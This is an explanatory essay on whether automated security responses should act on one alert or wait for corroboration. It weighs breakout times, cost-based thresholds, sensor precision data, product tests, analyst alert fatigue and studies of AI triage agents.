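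None of these intervals starts at the alert, which is when a policy on corroboration begins to matter. Many intruders go unnoticed for much longer than any check would take. The median time before detection was 14 days in Mandiant's cases and three days in Sophos's. In the Sophos data, theft came a little over three days into an attack and just under two hours before detection. Such a victim lost the data because no alert led to action in time, and waiting ten seconds for a second signal would have made no difference.

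### Attacks run largely by AI

Supporters of immediate response expect these times to shrink because an AI attacker doesn't have to stop to sleep or decide what to type next. Richard Werner's August 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar, *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, describes a case from that month in which an autonomous system carried out an intrusion into a major AI infrastructure platform from start to finish. CISA's November alert about attack tools driven by language models suggests that this was not an isolated case, although attackers can use such tools without leaving the whole attack to them.

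In a 2025 case, Unit 42 recovered scripts that spread ransomware across hundreds of systems and impaired security controls. Their unusually thorough comments and built-in alternatives for failed steps looked like the work of an AI coding assistant. A person could have planned the attack and used AI only to write the code, but the victim would still have had little time to react once the scripts ran.

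In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argues that fast attacks are an old problem that vendors have mistaken for a new one. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of infected systems every 8.5 seconds, without any AI. Language models are slow by comparison, and Hutchins thinks WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting. He would focus on preventing attacks, since good prevention also works against the fastest ones.

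His history partly supports automated response, even as it undermines the marketing. At Slammer's rate, infections would more than double during a ten-second check and multiply about 130-fold in a minute. Software that detects such a worm with high precision should respond almost immediately. AI probably adds more scale than speed. Unit 42 reports that attackers can now probe hundreds of targets in parallel and concentrate on the weak ones, so more organisations may face an intruder who never pauses.

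Sophos found only one verified use of generative AI by an attacker in its year of cases, a deepfake video that the recipient reported. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches. Both observations are good evidence about 2025, but they predate the autonomous intrusion of August 2026 and so are weaker evidence about what a defender should plan for now.

### When the second signal never comes

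A corroboration rule depends on a second sensor being able to report the intrusion, and often there isn't one. Sophos found unprotected systems in 29% of its cases, and Unit 42 investigated companies where one business unit had full endpoint protection and another had none, or had protection that no longer worked properly. Routers and remote-access gateways usually cannot run EDR software, according to Kutscher, and some espionage groups choose them for that reason. An attack like Snarky Spider's may leave no evidence on the company's computers because the thief uses a valid account on someone else's server.

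In other cases the evidence exists but the defender cannot use it in time. Palo Alto Networks reports that its investigators often found signs of an attack in the logs afterwards, while the victim's team had spent the critical early minutes piecing together data from disconnected systems. Some services deliver their logs in batches. If a sign-in record takes ten minutes to reach the SIEM, it will arrive too late for a policy that allows 30 seconds for confirmation. Other logs are deleted before anyone looks at them. Sophos encountered firewalls that kept records for seven days by default, and in some cases for only 24 hours.

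The attacker may also have removed the second signal. The ransomware scripts that Unit 42 recovered were partly meant to do this. CrowdStrike reports that another criminal group, Punk Spider, used AI-generated scripts to steal passwords and erase forensic evidence. A sensor that stops reporting just after an alert is therefore suspicious in itself, although it may also have stopped because someone closed the laptop.

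Silence from a working sensor B cuts the odds of an attack about tenfold, whether the alert came from sensor A or from R. After an alert from R, the odds fall from 50:1 to about 5:1. An attack is still the likely explanation, but a strict two-signal rule would prevent the response. If B was missing, late or disabled, its silence is not evidence of safety, and the odds stay at 50:1.

Unit 42's figures give some support to requiring independent signals. Of the intrusions it investigated, 87% involved at least two of the areas it tracks, such as computers, networks, cloud services and user accounts, so most serious attacks probably leave traces that more than one kind of sensor could detect. But Unit 42 counted these areas after each attack was over. The second trace may have appeared only when the intruder reached the second system, which a fast response is supposed to prevent.

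### Automated checks and human approval

Supporters of corroboration can reasonably answer the argument about speed by noting that software can query a second source within seconds. A ten-second check would take up about 0.6% of CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes. The delay matters much only in an extreme case such as the 27-second intruder, where it would take up more than a third of the time available.

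The reply holds if the second source covers the machine in question, its records have already arrived and the software has permission to search them. The query must also concern something that has already happened. Suppose someone uses a decoy password from a laptop. The software can immediately look up whether a password-stealing program ran on that laptop a minute earlier, but not whether the laptop is about to connect to the file server. If only the intruder's next move would confirm the alert, the software has to wait for the attack to progress. An AI agent can also make a quick check slow by repeatedly querying for more evidence.

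Human approval takes much longer. Even if an analyst is on duty, taking 15 minutes to read the case and approve the response uses half of the average breakout time. In the Sophos data, criminals deployed 88% of ransomware outside the victim's business hours. In a wider set of 321 attacks since 2023 for which Sophos could establish the starting time, 37% began between 11 pm and 3 am. Over half of the organisations in its 2026 report have 250 or fewer employees, and many of those presumably have no one watching alerts at 2 am, so a request for approval sent then could wait six hours.

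Much of the evidence on attacker speed is therefore a reason not to wait for a person, but it does little to show that one signal is enough. Unit 42 recommends that software contain threats autonomously, and also that it correlate events from accounts, computers, networks and cloud services so that defenders can tell a coordinated attack from noise. CrowdStrike likewise promotes its ability to connect signals from different areas. An organisation could follow these vendors' advice and still require two signals, as long as software does the checking.

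The case for acting on one signal is strongest when the signal is as good as R's, nothing else can confirm it in time and the damage is already under way. Suppose a program starts encrypting a hospital's records server at 2 am, and the network logs arrive ten minutes late. If the software waits for them, the hospital could lose most of its files. Isolating the server would stop the staff from reading records, but if the alert is true, they are about to lose access anyway. If it is false, and the program is only a new backup tool, the isolation itself causes the outage. An isolation that the software lifts when the logs arrive would then do less harm than one that lasts until morning.

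## The case for setting the evidence by the cost of the action

Whether software should isolate a hospital's records server depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm the isolation would do if there were no attack. People who reject requiring a fixed number of signals therefore set a separate threshold of evidence for each response.

### Where the threshold comes from

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is true, *F* the harm of acting on a false alert, and *M* the harm that acting on a true alert prevents. If the software acts, it prevents *M* with probability *p* and causes *F* with probability 1 − *p*. On average, acting beats doing nothing when

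*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Equivalently, the odds of an attack must exceed *F*/*M*. Only the ratio matters, so the two harms can be measured in dollars, hours of lost work or points on a scale, as long as both use the same unit.

*M* covers only the damage that the response can still prevent, so it is usually smaller than the total damage of the attack. If a thief has already copied every file on a laptop, isolating the laptop achieves little, however serious the theft.

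Suppose that wrongly isolating a clerk's laptop does 1 point of harm and that isolating it during a real attack prevents 50. Isolating it is then worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 1/51, or about 2%. For the hospital's records server, suppose the figures are 200 and 300, which raises the threshold to 40%. Isolating the server in time prevents six times as much harm as isolating the laptop, but a mistake does 200 times as much, so the server requires much stronger evidence.

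The table applies these figures to the sensors from the earlier examples. A positive number means isolating the machine is better than leaving it alone.

| Evidence | Probability of attack | Average gain, laptop | Average gain, server |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alert from sensor A | 0.9% | −0.5 | −196 |
| Sensor A and a sign-in at an odd hour | 8% | +3 | −159 |
| Sensors A and B, independent | 45% | +22 | +24 |
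| Rule R alone | 98% | +49 | +290 |

One alert from sensor A isn't enough to justify isolating the laptop or the server, but two independent alerts justify isolating both, which is consistent with a two-signal rule. However, adding the odd-hour sign-in as the second signal would justify isolating only the laptop, while a single alert from rule R would justify isolating either machine. If a working sensor B stayed silent after R's alert, a strict two-signal rule would leave the server connected and give up an average gain of about 217 points.

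### Putting costs into the decision

In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues (2000) gave each kind of attack a damage cost and a response cost. An attack that gained full control of a machine had a damage cost of 100 and a response cost of 40 or 60, depending on the technique. Scanning a network for weaknesses had a damage cost of 2 and a response cost of 5 or 7. Their software responded only if the damage cost was higher than the response cost, so it only logged scans. On simulated traffic from a military network, this rule reduced the combined cost of attacks, responses and false alarms by about 9% compared with responding to every detected intrusion.

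The software ignored the chance that the alert was false when it decided whether to respond. Lee and colleagues included a penalty for false alarms when they totalled the costs, but not in that decision. The target's importance had no effect on the decision either, because they multiplied both costs by the same number, such as 5 for a firewall or 1 for a Windows workstation. A given kind of attack would therefore lead to a response on every machine or on none. The laptop and the server differ because *F* and *M* do not rise together.

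Later systems chose whole sequences of responses, often with game theory or with reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error in a simulation. Huang, Robin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response*, attribute these systems' limited use in industry to heavy computation and a lack of trust. They also object that researchers often treat a response as being as simple as pushing a button, when a real one can involve several steps and different vendors' tools.

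The costs in such systems often come from simple ratings. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), an outside party rated each class of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The cost of shutting down an application is the machine's full availability rating, and the cost of restricting the machine's network access is half that rating. The defending agent aims to keep the total of these costs and the attacker's damage low. The researchers assumed the figure of one half, which is plausible for many machines but low for a server whose only purpose is to answer requests from the network.

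Other researchers treat containment as an optimal-stopping problem, which means choosing the best moment to act when waiting brings more information but may also do harm. In *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021), the defender has one action, blocking the gateway between the organisation and the internet. In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021), Hammar and Stadler extended this to three actions in a fixed order. The defender first revokes users' certificates, then blocks addresses that the intrusion detector has flagged, and finally blocks all incoming traffic.

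In *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022), Hammar and Stadler describe software that counts alerts and login attempts every 30 seconds and updates the probability that an intrusion is under way. They prove that the best policy is to act when this probability passes a threshold. If higher counts point consistently towards an attack, the threshold for each further action is at least as high as the one before. This is a mathematical argument for graduated responses, and the defender in the paper also begins with the least disruptive action.

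The numbers behind the thresholds are less persuasive. Hammar and Stadler's policy maximises a score that adds points for keeping the service running and stopping intrusions, and subtracts points for time under attack. They chose 1 point for each step of normal service, a loss of 10 for each step under intrusion and a reward parameter of 50 for stopping an intrusion. They also assumed a 1% chance that an intrusion would start in any step, or one every 50 minutes on average. An ordinary company could use their method but would need its own thresholds.

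Optimal stopping accounts for the option to act later, which the simple formula omits because it compares acting now only with never acting. Often the real alternative is to act in ten seconds. When sensors A and B have raised alerts, isolating the hospital's server at once gains about 24 points on average. Waiting for sensor C, and isolating the server only if C also raises an alert, would gain about 120 if the attack did no damage in the meantime. Waiting would still be better even if the delay reduced *M* by three quarters.

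*When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a fixed number of signals. It uses a mathematical model of decoy systems that an organisation sets up to catch malicious employees, and compares acting on an employee's first, second or third contact with a decoy. It optimises the number of decoys and the length of monitoring separately for each rule.

| Costs in the model | Change in total cost from requiring two contacts instead of one (median) |
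|---|---|
| False accusation costs ten times as much as attack damage | −74% |
| Both cost the same | −42% |
| Attack damage costs ten times as much as a false accusation | +9% |

Requiring three contacts always cost least when a false accusation was at least as expensive as attack damage, and requiring one usually cost least when attack damage was ten times as expensive as a false accusation. Requiring two was never the cheapest rule. The model assumes that one employee in five is malicious, and repeated contacts by one person are not independent signals, so the percentages are weak evidence about sensors A and B. But the result supports the objection to choosing a number before considering the costs.

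### AgentSOC

A recent design for AI agents includes business costs directly. In Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, a language model proposes several explanations for an alert, and other software checks them against a map of the network and its permissions. The system then ranks the possible responses by the score

0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact,

where both quantities run from 0 to 1. The organisation can change the weights. Plans with a high projected impact go to an analyst, and the others may run automatically.

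In the demonstration, a finance analyst's account requested access to a database server it had never used. AgentSOC recommended isolating the analyst's workstation because that option scored highest, at 0.599, with 0.92 for containment and 0.15 for business impact. Disabling the account scored 0.498, and continued monitoring scored 0.105.

The score does not include the probability of an attack, so isolation would have ranked first even if the alert had been as weak as one from sensor A. Multiplying the containment values by that probability makes monitoring the better choice whenever the probability is below about 8%. The language model did assign confidence values to its explanations, with 0.74 for stolen credentials and 0.21 for a harmless misconfiguration. But the system discarded the harmless explanation because it found no service or task linked to the user, although an employee doing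 a colleague a favour might leave no such record.

Roy and Singh acknowledge that AgentSOC's impact scores are simplified estimates. They tested the design on a synthetic network of 50 machines and did not carry out the responses. AgentSOC is a useful example of how an agent could weigh business harm, but the test cannot show that its weights are right.

### Making a wrong response cheaper

An organisation can also change the response so that a mistake does less harm. Suppose the software isolates the hospital's server for only ten minutes, until the late network logs arrive, and reconnects it if they show nothing suspicious. If this lowers *F* from 200 to 20 and leaves *M* at 300, the threshold falls from 40% to about 6%. The software could instead block only the server's connections to the internet, so that wards can still read records. That would not stop encryption, so *M* might fall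 to 150, but with an *F* of 5 the threshold would be about 3%. At a probability of 8%, either measure would be worth taking, whereas full isolation until morning would be a bad mistake.

Software can respond narrowly only if it can identify what to block. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) presents a system that traces how programs, files and connections on a machine affect one another. Its blocking plans cover 30 of these links, while the raw alerts it starts from covered between 62,125 and 95,000 items.

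*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent that may carry out only reversible responses on its own. It needs a person's permission to wipe data or destroy a credential, and it must write a script to undo every action it proposes. Before containment, it tests the command on a simulated copy of the network. The test could show, for example, that a suspect machine is the network's only DNS server, so isolating it would cut off everyone.

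*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), which deals with server faults, uses a finer scale. The researchers labelled 30 past recoveries by hand, then scored types of action for reversibility. Restoring an earlier configuration scored 0.90 and restarting a service 0.10. Their software combines this score with the action's estimated reach and sends anything below a set level to a person for review. However, it measures reach relative to the most far-reaching option in the same incident, so adding a drastic option to the list can make a moderate one look safer.

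Some losses remain after the software undoes an action. SENTINEL-RL counts ending a live session as reversible, but the user loses any unsaved work. Reconnecting a records server does not make up for treatment postponed while it was offline. *F* has to include these losses even if the technical change lasts only a minute.

Some responses also destroy evidence permanently. Shutting down a computer clears its working memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder's program, while isolating it from the network usually leaves the memory intact. Gao, Hammar and Li's *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* describes a language-model planner that treats preserving evidence as a separate stage. In its ransomware example, responders disconnect the infected server and copy its entire disk before they wipe it. The planner is designed to minimise recovery time, measured in minutes, and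 starts from the assumption that an attack has happened, so it doesn't account for the harm of responding to a false alert.

### Approval by an analyst

The formula can also include another safeguard, asking an analyst to approve the response. The analyst's judgement should raise or lower *p*, but *M* shrinks while the software waits. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this trade-off by simulating 73 attacks on a large technology company. When people reviewed every alert, the median time to contain an attack was 28.7 minutes, almost the same as CrowdStrike's average breakout time. When software acted on a language model's verdict, the median was 8.9 minutes, but 2 of its 16 actions a day hit legitimate activity. It also contained only 17 attacks, compared with 32 under human review, because the model dismissed many real ones.

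For the hospital's server, suppose an analyst is right nine times in ten and a half-hour wait reduces *M* from 300 to 200. After alerts from sensors A and B, waiting for the analyst's approval is better than acting at once, gaining about 70 points instead of about 24. After an alert from rule R, waiting is worse, gaining only 176 points instead of 290.

The answer also depends on staffing. If nobody will read the request until morning and *M* will have fallen to 30 by then, waiting after alerts from A and B gains about 1 point, so the software should isolate the server immediately. An analyst who tends to accept whatever the software proposes would also add less than calculated here. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in running computer services, lists overtrust among the established risks of automation.

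### Guessed costs and unreliable probabilities

All of these calculations depend on estimates, and the decision about the hospital's server is particularly sensitive to them. If *F* were 250 instead of 200, the server's threshold would rise just above 45%, and two alerts would no longer justify isolating it. No hospital can estimate the loss from an hour without records precisely enough to distinguish those two values. The decision about the laptop is much less sensitive, since *F* could be 40 times higher without changing what to do after two alerts.

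Lee and colleagues warned early on that attempts to quantify every cost usually give misleading results, and recommended relative scales instead. But a relative scale still requires people to agree on what is worse. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of people which of two plans was better for recovering from harm that an AI agent had caused. Agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The plans covered many kinds of harm besides intrusions, but a ward manager and a security analyst would probably disagree about the records server too.

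The choice of penalties can also affect how well an automated defender performs. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (2026) compares containment software trained under four sets of penalties. The version with the harshest penalty for false positives did worst relative to an ideal decision-maker, and its results varied widely. Some systems use the same penalties for every machine. *OpenSec* (2026), a training environment for AI agents, gives 1 point for a correct containment and deducts half a point for a wrong one. This implies that an agent should contain a machine when the probability of being correct is above about a third, whether the machine is a laptop or a hospital server.

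According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), cost-based thresholds usually stay hidden inside the model, so analysts see a confidence score but not the assumption about harm that turned it into a recommendation. Supporters of the cost-based approach can fairly answer that every response policy contains such an assumption, and that writing down *F* and *M* at least lets a hospital object to them.

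The probabilities are no easier to obtain, because they depend on the base rate of malicious sessions, which few organisations know to within a factor of ten. The 45% figure for sensors A and B is based on 10 malicious sessions a day. With only one a day, the probability after the same two alerts is about 7.5%, which is high enough to justify acting on the laptop but far too low for the server.

A confidence score from an AI model may not help either. In Canale's simulation, software that acted only when the model's stated confidence was at least 95% was still wrong in about 9% of its actions. Some smaller models that Canale trained for triage output a confidence of 90% with every answer, so no threshold could separate their better answers from their worse ones.

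Canale also tried to train one such model to apply a threshold based on the harm of a wrong decision. Under the original rewards, closing an alert was the better choice whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%. A fivefold penalty for closing a real attack lowered that threshold to about 15%, which should have made the model more cautious. For kinds of attack it had not seen in training, wrongful closures fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in another. Canale attributes part of this to a training method that rescales the rewards, so the larger penalty often had no effect. Choosing a suitable penalty therefore does not guarantee that the trained model will apply the intended threshold.

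### When cheap responses add up

The formula applies to each alert separately. Suppose a faulty update makes a sensor flag 2,000 laptops in a hospital, and past experience suggests that 5% of such alerts are true. Each alert exceeds the 2% threshold, so the software isolates every laptop. But the alerts share a cause, so they are probably all false, and isolating all the laptops does much more than 2,000 times the harm of isolating one, because nurses can no longer borrow a colleague's machine.

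*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous" and recommends nested limits, including caps on how often an agent may act. A hospital might let software isolate 20 laptops an hour and require approval for any more. The cap would limit the damage from the faulty update, but it would also slow the response to ransomware that had actually reached 2,000 laptops. The hospital might therefore exempt alerts like R's from the cap, or at least send the approval request straight to someone on call.

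### Two signals as an approximation

These difficulties give people who accept the formula a reason to use a simpler rule in practice. With sensors A and B, requiring two alerts gives the same answer as the formula whenever *F*/*M* is between 0.009 and 0.81, because one alert is too weak anywhere in that range and two are enough. If isolating the server saves 300 points, the rule works for any *F* from 3 to 243. A ward manager who puts *F* at 240 and an analyst who puts it at 50 would both require two alerts.

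The approximation works only if the second signal is strong. If the odd-hour sign-in replaces the alert from sensor B, the upper limit falls from 0.81 to 0.09, far below the hospital server's ratio of 0.67.

Supporters of the cost-based approach would still want exceptions. An alert from rule R should be enough by itself, and so should one from sensor A if the response only asks a user to sign in again. Isolating a machine may require more than two alerts if it could endanger patients. For the many cases in between, an analyst at 2 am can check for an alert from a second sensor much faster than they can find out how badly an hour without records would affect the ward.

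## How reliable sensors and the people who read them are

The calculations so far used invented error rates for sensors A and B and for the analyst who approves a response. Real figures are scarce because few organisations let outsiders study their alerts. One that did is the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre at the University of Illinois with thousands of servers and a nine-person SOC. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined 115 million alerts raised between 2018 and 2022 by Zeek, the centre's open-source network sensor, and compared them with the SOC's reports on 11 successful attacks from the same years.

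### One team's alerts

Until August 2020, Zeek raised an average of 134,000 alerts a day, partly because a botnet, a large group of hijacked computers, spent early 2018 scanning the centre's network. From December 2020, with better-tuned rules, the average was 24,000. Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from this later period by cause. Successful attacks caused 0.01% of them, and failed attacks, nearly all of them scans, caused 27%. Another 49% were benign triggers, alerts on activity that matched the rule but had a legitimate explanation. The remaining 24% had no clear cause and may include attacks that nobody noticed.

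Security companies that the centre had hired to probe its defences set off 2.7 million alerts. The rules correctly detected the probing, but the centre had asked for it. Whether such alerts count as false positives depends on what the sensor is meant to find, and that choice greatly changes its measured precision.

| What counts as a true alert | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|
| A successful attack | 0.01% |
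| Any attack, successful or not | 27% |
| Anything that matched its rule | At least 76% |

The last figure overstates how well Zeek performed, because more than a third of the benign triggers were notices about failures in Zeek's own logging, which hardly count as detecting something suspicious. Without them, the figure would be about 59%.

Which row applies to an automated response depends on the action. Blocking an outsider's address makes sense even if the attack failed, but isolating a server the outsider failed to enter does not. The first row therefore applies to high-risk responses.

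That first row is based on very few attacks. Only three succeeded in the later period, and one of them caused 1,101 of their 1,114 alerts. In that attack, an intruder took over a database server and used it to try more than a thousand logins elsewhere. The other two attacks caused 12 alerts and 1 alert, so without the first, fewer than one alert in a million would have come from a successful attack. On the day of each attack, though, the affected machine had an unusually rare set of alerts, which gives some support for judging alerts by their rarity as well as their number.

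Over the whole study, the centre suffered about one successful attack every four months, which is close to the rate at which rule R had a precision of only about 5%. Failed attacks were far more common. Yang and colleagues found that those in the later period came from 721,169 outside addresses.

The centre also used an automated system that blocks network addresses, which handled 45% of the later alerts without an analyst. The system acted only on patterns in which the SOC had high confidence, yet about 39% of the alerts it handled were benign triggers, such as scans by security companies. High confidence in a pattern therefore did not guarantee high precision. An occasional wrong block on an outside address probably does little harm, so the policy may still have been sensible, but evidence of that quality would not justify isolating a hospital's records server.

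Zeek also raised no relevant alert for 4 of the 11 successful attacks. Account holders discovered two of these, and other people or tools discovered the rest. Zeek was best at detecting what intruders did after they got in, particularly if they scanned other machines or guessed passwords. It had little to detect when someone signed in with a stolen password and copied a few meeting notes. If the centre had required Zeek to confirm alerts from another sensor, software could not have responded automatically to any of these four attacks.

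One of the four involved a stolen account that ran cryptocurrency-mining software on the centre's computers. The SOC then wrote a rule to detect such activity, and it caught the next case. A sensor's miss rate can therefore change when its rules change, and 11 attacks are too few to estimate it well. The centre's network was also unusually open to outside researchers, and the study covered no alerts from EDR software, so another organisation's figures could be very different.

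### Where "99% false positives" comes from

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs. The number in the title comes from one lead analyst at a company that monitors other organisations' networks, who said that 99% of its alarms were false positives "but we still have to look at them". Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite the interviews for a false-positive rate that analysts in general describe. This gives too much weight to one person's estimate, since nobody counted the alarms.

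Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of the 99% to benign triggers, such as correct warnings about outdated versions of Java that customers had decided to keep, so the figure also doesn't measure how badly the company's tools worked. Other cases are harder to classify. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database. The rule matched the words it was written to detect, but most people would call the alarm false. The analysts could not switch the rule off because they also used it to detect real attempts to tamper with the database.

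Estimates of precision varied widely among the survey's 20 respondents. One said that one in every 100 alerts they investigated was a real threat, while another said 50 in every 200. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, but only six thought current intrusion detectors were inadequate at detecting attacks, and seven disagreed.

*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found disagreements between SOC managers and their analysts, but the interviewees did not regard false positives as a major problem. The apparent conflict with the 99% figure may largely be a difference in vocabulary, since an analyst who calls an alert noise or a benign trigger may not count it as a false positive.

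### What product tests can measure

Laboratory tests show missed attacks more clearly because the testers launch every attack themselves. In its *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025), the Austrian testing organisation AV-Comparatives ran 50 attacks against each of 12 products. Each attack tried to gain a foothold on one computer, then to spread, and finally to steal or damage data. Every product stopped every attack before the end, but the products differed considerably in how many attacks they blocked on the first computer and in how much trouble their false alarms caused.

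| Product | Attacks blocked automatically in the first phase | Cost of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 100% | None |
| Elastic | 98% | Low |
| CrowdStrike | 92% | None |
| ESET | 90% | Moderate |
| Kaspersky | 86% | Moderate |
| Vendor B (anonymous) | 80% | High |
| Vendor A (anonymous) | 74% | None |

NIST's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms may well hold when someone adjusts one product's settings, but it does not explain the differences between these products, since Vendor B did badly on both measures and Bitdefender did well on both. Some organisations could therefore reduce both kinds of error by replacing their first sensor before they add a second.

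Products did better on false alarms in a later test, SE Labs' *Enterprise Endpoint Security* (2026), published in July. None blocked any of the legitimate applications or websites in the test, and a couple missed one or two targeted attacks each. But ordinary applications and websites are relatively easy to recognise as harmless. An administrator who copies files between servers and creates accounts behaves much more like an intruder.

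AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) includes harmless administrative work alongside a 14-stage attack, and has the products detect without blocking. Nine products passed. AV-Comparatives names only those that pass, so the published results give little information about how often the others raised false alerts.

MITRE, a US research organisation, tests security products by imitating known groups of attackers, but does not rank the products. Eleven vendors took part in the December 2025 round. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did not, according to *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, a commentary by the research firm Forrester. For the same attacks, products from CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful of alerts, while those from Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds. Forrester's *Go Beyond the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation to the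 True Cost* reports an even wider gap a year earlier, when some products raised fewer than 10 alerts of high or critical severity across three scenarios and one raised more than 5,000.

Forrester thinks the products that raised fewer alerts did not necessarily detect less, because they combined related alerts into a single case. This is a serious problem for any policy that only counts alerts. One attack could meet a two-alert requirement a hundred times over with one product and never meet it with another, even though both detected the same activity.

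A product that raises few alerts isn't necessarily accurate either. Cybereason's product was among those with the fewest alerts in one MITRE test, but in another, where all the activity was harmless, it wrongly blocked something, as did products from Cynet and Sophos. MITRE dropped a further test, in which an attacker tampered with the trust between sign-in systems, because the attack was too hard to distinguish from legitimate administration. If the test's designers can't reliably tell the two apart, a detection rule probably can't do so from a log record.

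Readers of vendors' advertisements also need to know what MITRE means by detection. According to *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024), an analysis of earlier rounds, a step in an attack counts towards a product's visibility even if the product only recorded data about it. A separate measure, analytic coverage, counts the steps that the product identified as suspicious. A product could therefore have full visibility of an attack without raising an alert that software could act on.

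Individual rules also differ in reliability. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of how to write less noisy rules for network sensors, reports that researchers disagree about the main fault of existing rules. Some emphasise attacks that no rule covers, while others worry more about rules that are not specific enough, because they create so much unnecessary work. A rule can also miss an attack it was written to detect. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran describe an experiment in which Uetz and colleagues devised ways around widely used SIEM rules and evaded nearly half of them on a live company network.

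None of these tests can establish a false-alarm rate as low as R's. A laboratory would have to run several million harmless sessions to tell a rule that flags one in a million from one that flags one in 100,000. The tests are useful for finding products that miss attacks or block ordinary work, but an organisation needs its own records to measure a rule's precision on its own network.

### Overload, boredom and distrust

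People use the term "alert fatigue" for several problems. Ndichu and colleagues define it by three measures, any one of which can be enough: the share of alerts that nobody examines, the share of harmless alerts that analysts mistake for attacks, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. By this definition, a SOC can have alert fatigue even if none of its analysts are tired, because it has too few of them.

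The evidence for overload is strong. After automatic blocking, the Illinois SOC still had about 13,800 alerts a day for nine people. If all nine worked every day and spent one minute on each alert, they would each need more than 25 hours a day. They must have ignored most of the alerts or dealt with them in bulk.

Vendor surveys give a similar impression, though vendors have an obvious interest in that result. In a 2024 survey by Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software, analysts said 62% of alerts went ignored, and 71% of the analysts feared missing a real attack, according to Cybersecurity Insiders' *Restoring SOC Team Confidence Amid Waves of False Positives* (2025). A year earlier, 90% of the 2,000 analysts Vectra surveyed considered their detection tools effective, as Security Magazine's *90% of SOC analysts believe current threat detection tools are effective* (2023) reports.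 People can hold both opinions at once, but the contrast is a reason for caution in treating either as a measure of performance.

There is much less evidence that analysts become less accurate as a shift goes on. Ndichu and colleagues support this claim with the impressions of Alahmadi's interviewees and reports by practitioners. Only a small share of the 87 core studies in their survey provide evidence from working SOCs. The review they consider closest to their own, published by Tariq and colleagues in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025, organises the research by how software can replace, assist or work with analysts, so it covers remedies more than the size of the decline. The idea that tired analysts make worse decisions is therefore plausible but still largely an assumption in this field.

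Experiments provide better evidence that people miss rare targets. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises a study in which participants became worse at spotting malicious emails as the proportion of such emails fell. The decline was logarithmic, so each halving of the proportion reduced detection by roughly the same amount. Boredom may be partly responsible. Hiring more analysts would not necessarily help, because each would still see almost nothing but harmless activity.

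The cry-wolf effect is a separate phenomenon in which people who have heard many false alarms stop responding to true ones. This can be reasonable. Someone who dismissed every alert from sensor A without reading it would be right 99% of the time. Telling analysts to take such alerts more seriously would mostly waste their time, whereas raising the alerts' precision would give them a reason to pay attention.

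In the experiment that comes closest to testing the cry-wolf effect, Dutt and colleagues (2012) trained one group on simulated alarms of which 52% were real and another on alarms of which 12% were real. Both groups then judged a new set in which 32% were real. The people who had trained with few real alarms detected fewer attacks, as the effect predicts, but they also mistook more harmless activity for attacks. Scepticism alone should have reduced those mistakes, so a better explanation is that they had seen too few real attacks to learn what one looked like.

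Distrust can also lead security staff to turn off automatic responses. Before the theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target in 2013, a newly installed sensor detected the malware and raised an alarm. The company's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The sensor software could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is not unusual, because many SOCs have seen too many false positives to let software do anything disruptive. Opponents of a two-signal requirement could fairly cite this case, since a single alarm was correct and neither people nor software responded.

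### When the agent is wrong

AI agents could reduce the overload by reading alerts first, but their verdicts also influence the analysts who check them. Bono (2025) tested this with 167 professional analysts in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Each analyst had to sort 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or running malicious software). Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

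One group of 56 analysts saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it considered malicious first, and learned roughly how often it was right. A second group of 59 got the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had arranged them, and a control group of 52 got them in random order. The agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted some by attributing false verdicts to it, with plausible explanations. Each queue contained one malicious email that the agent had supposedly judged harmless and one harmless email that it had supposedly judged malicious.

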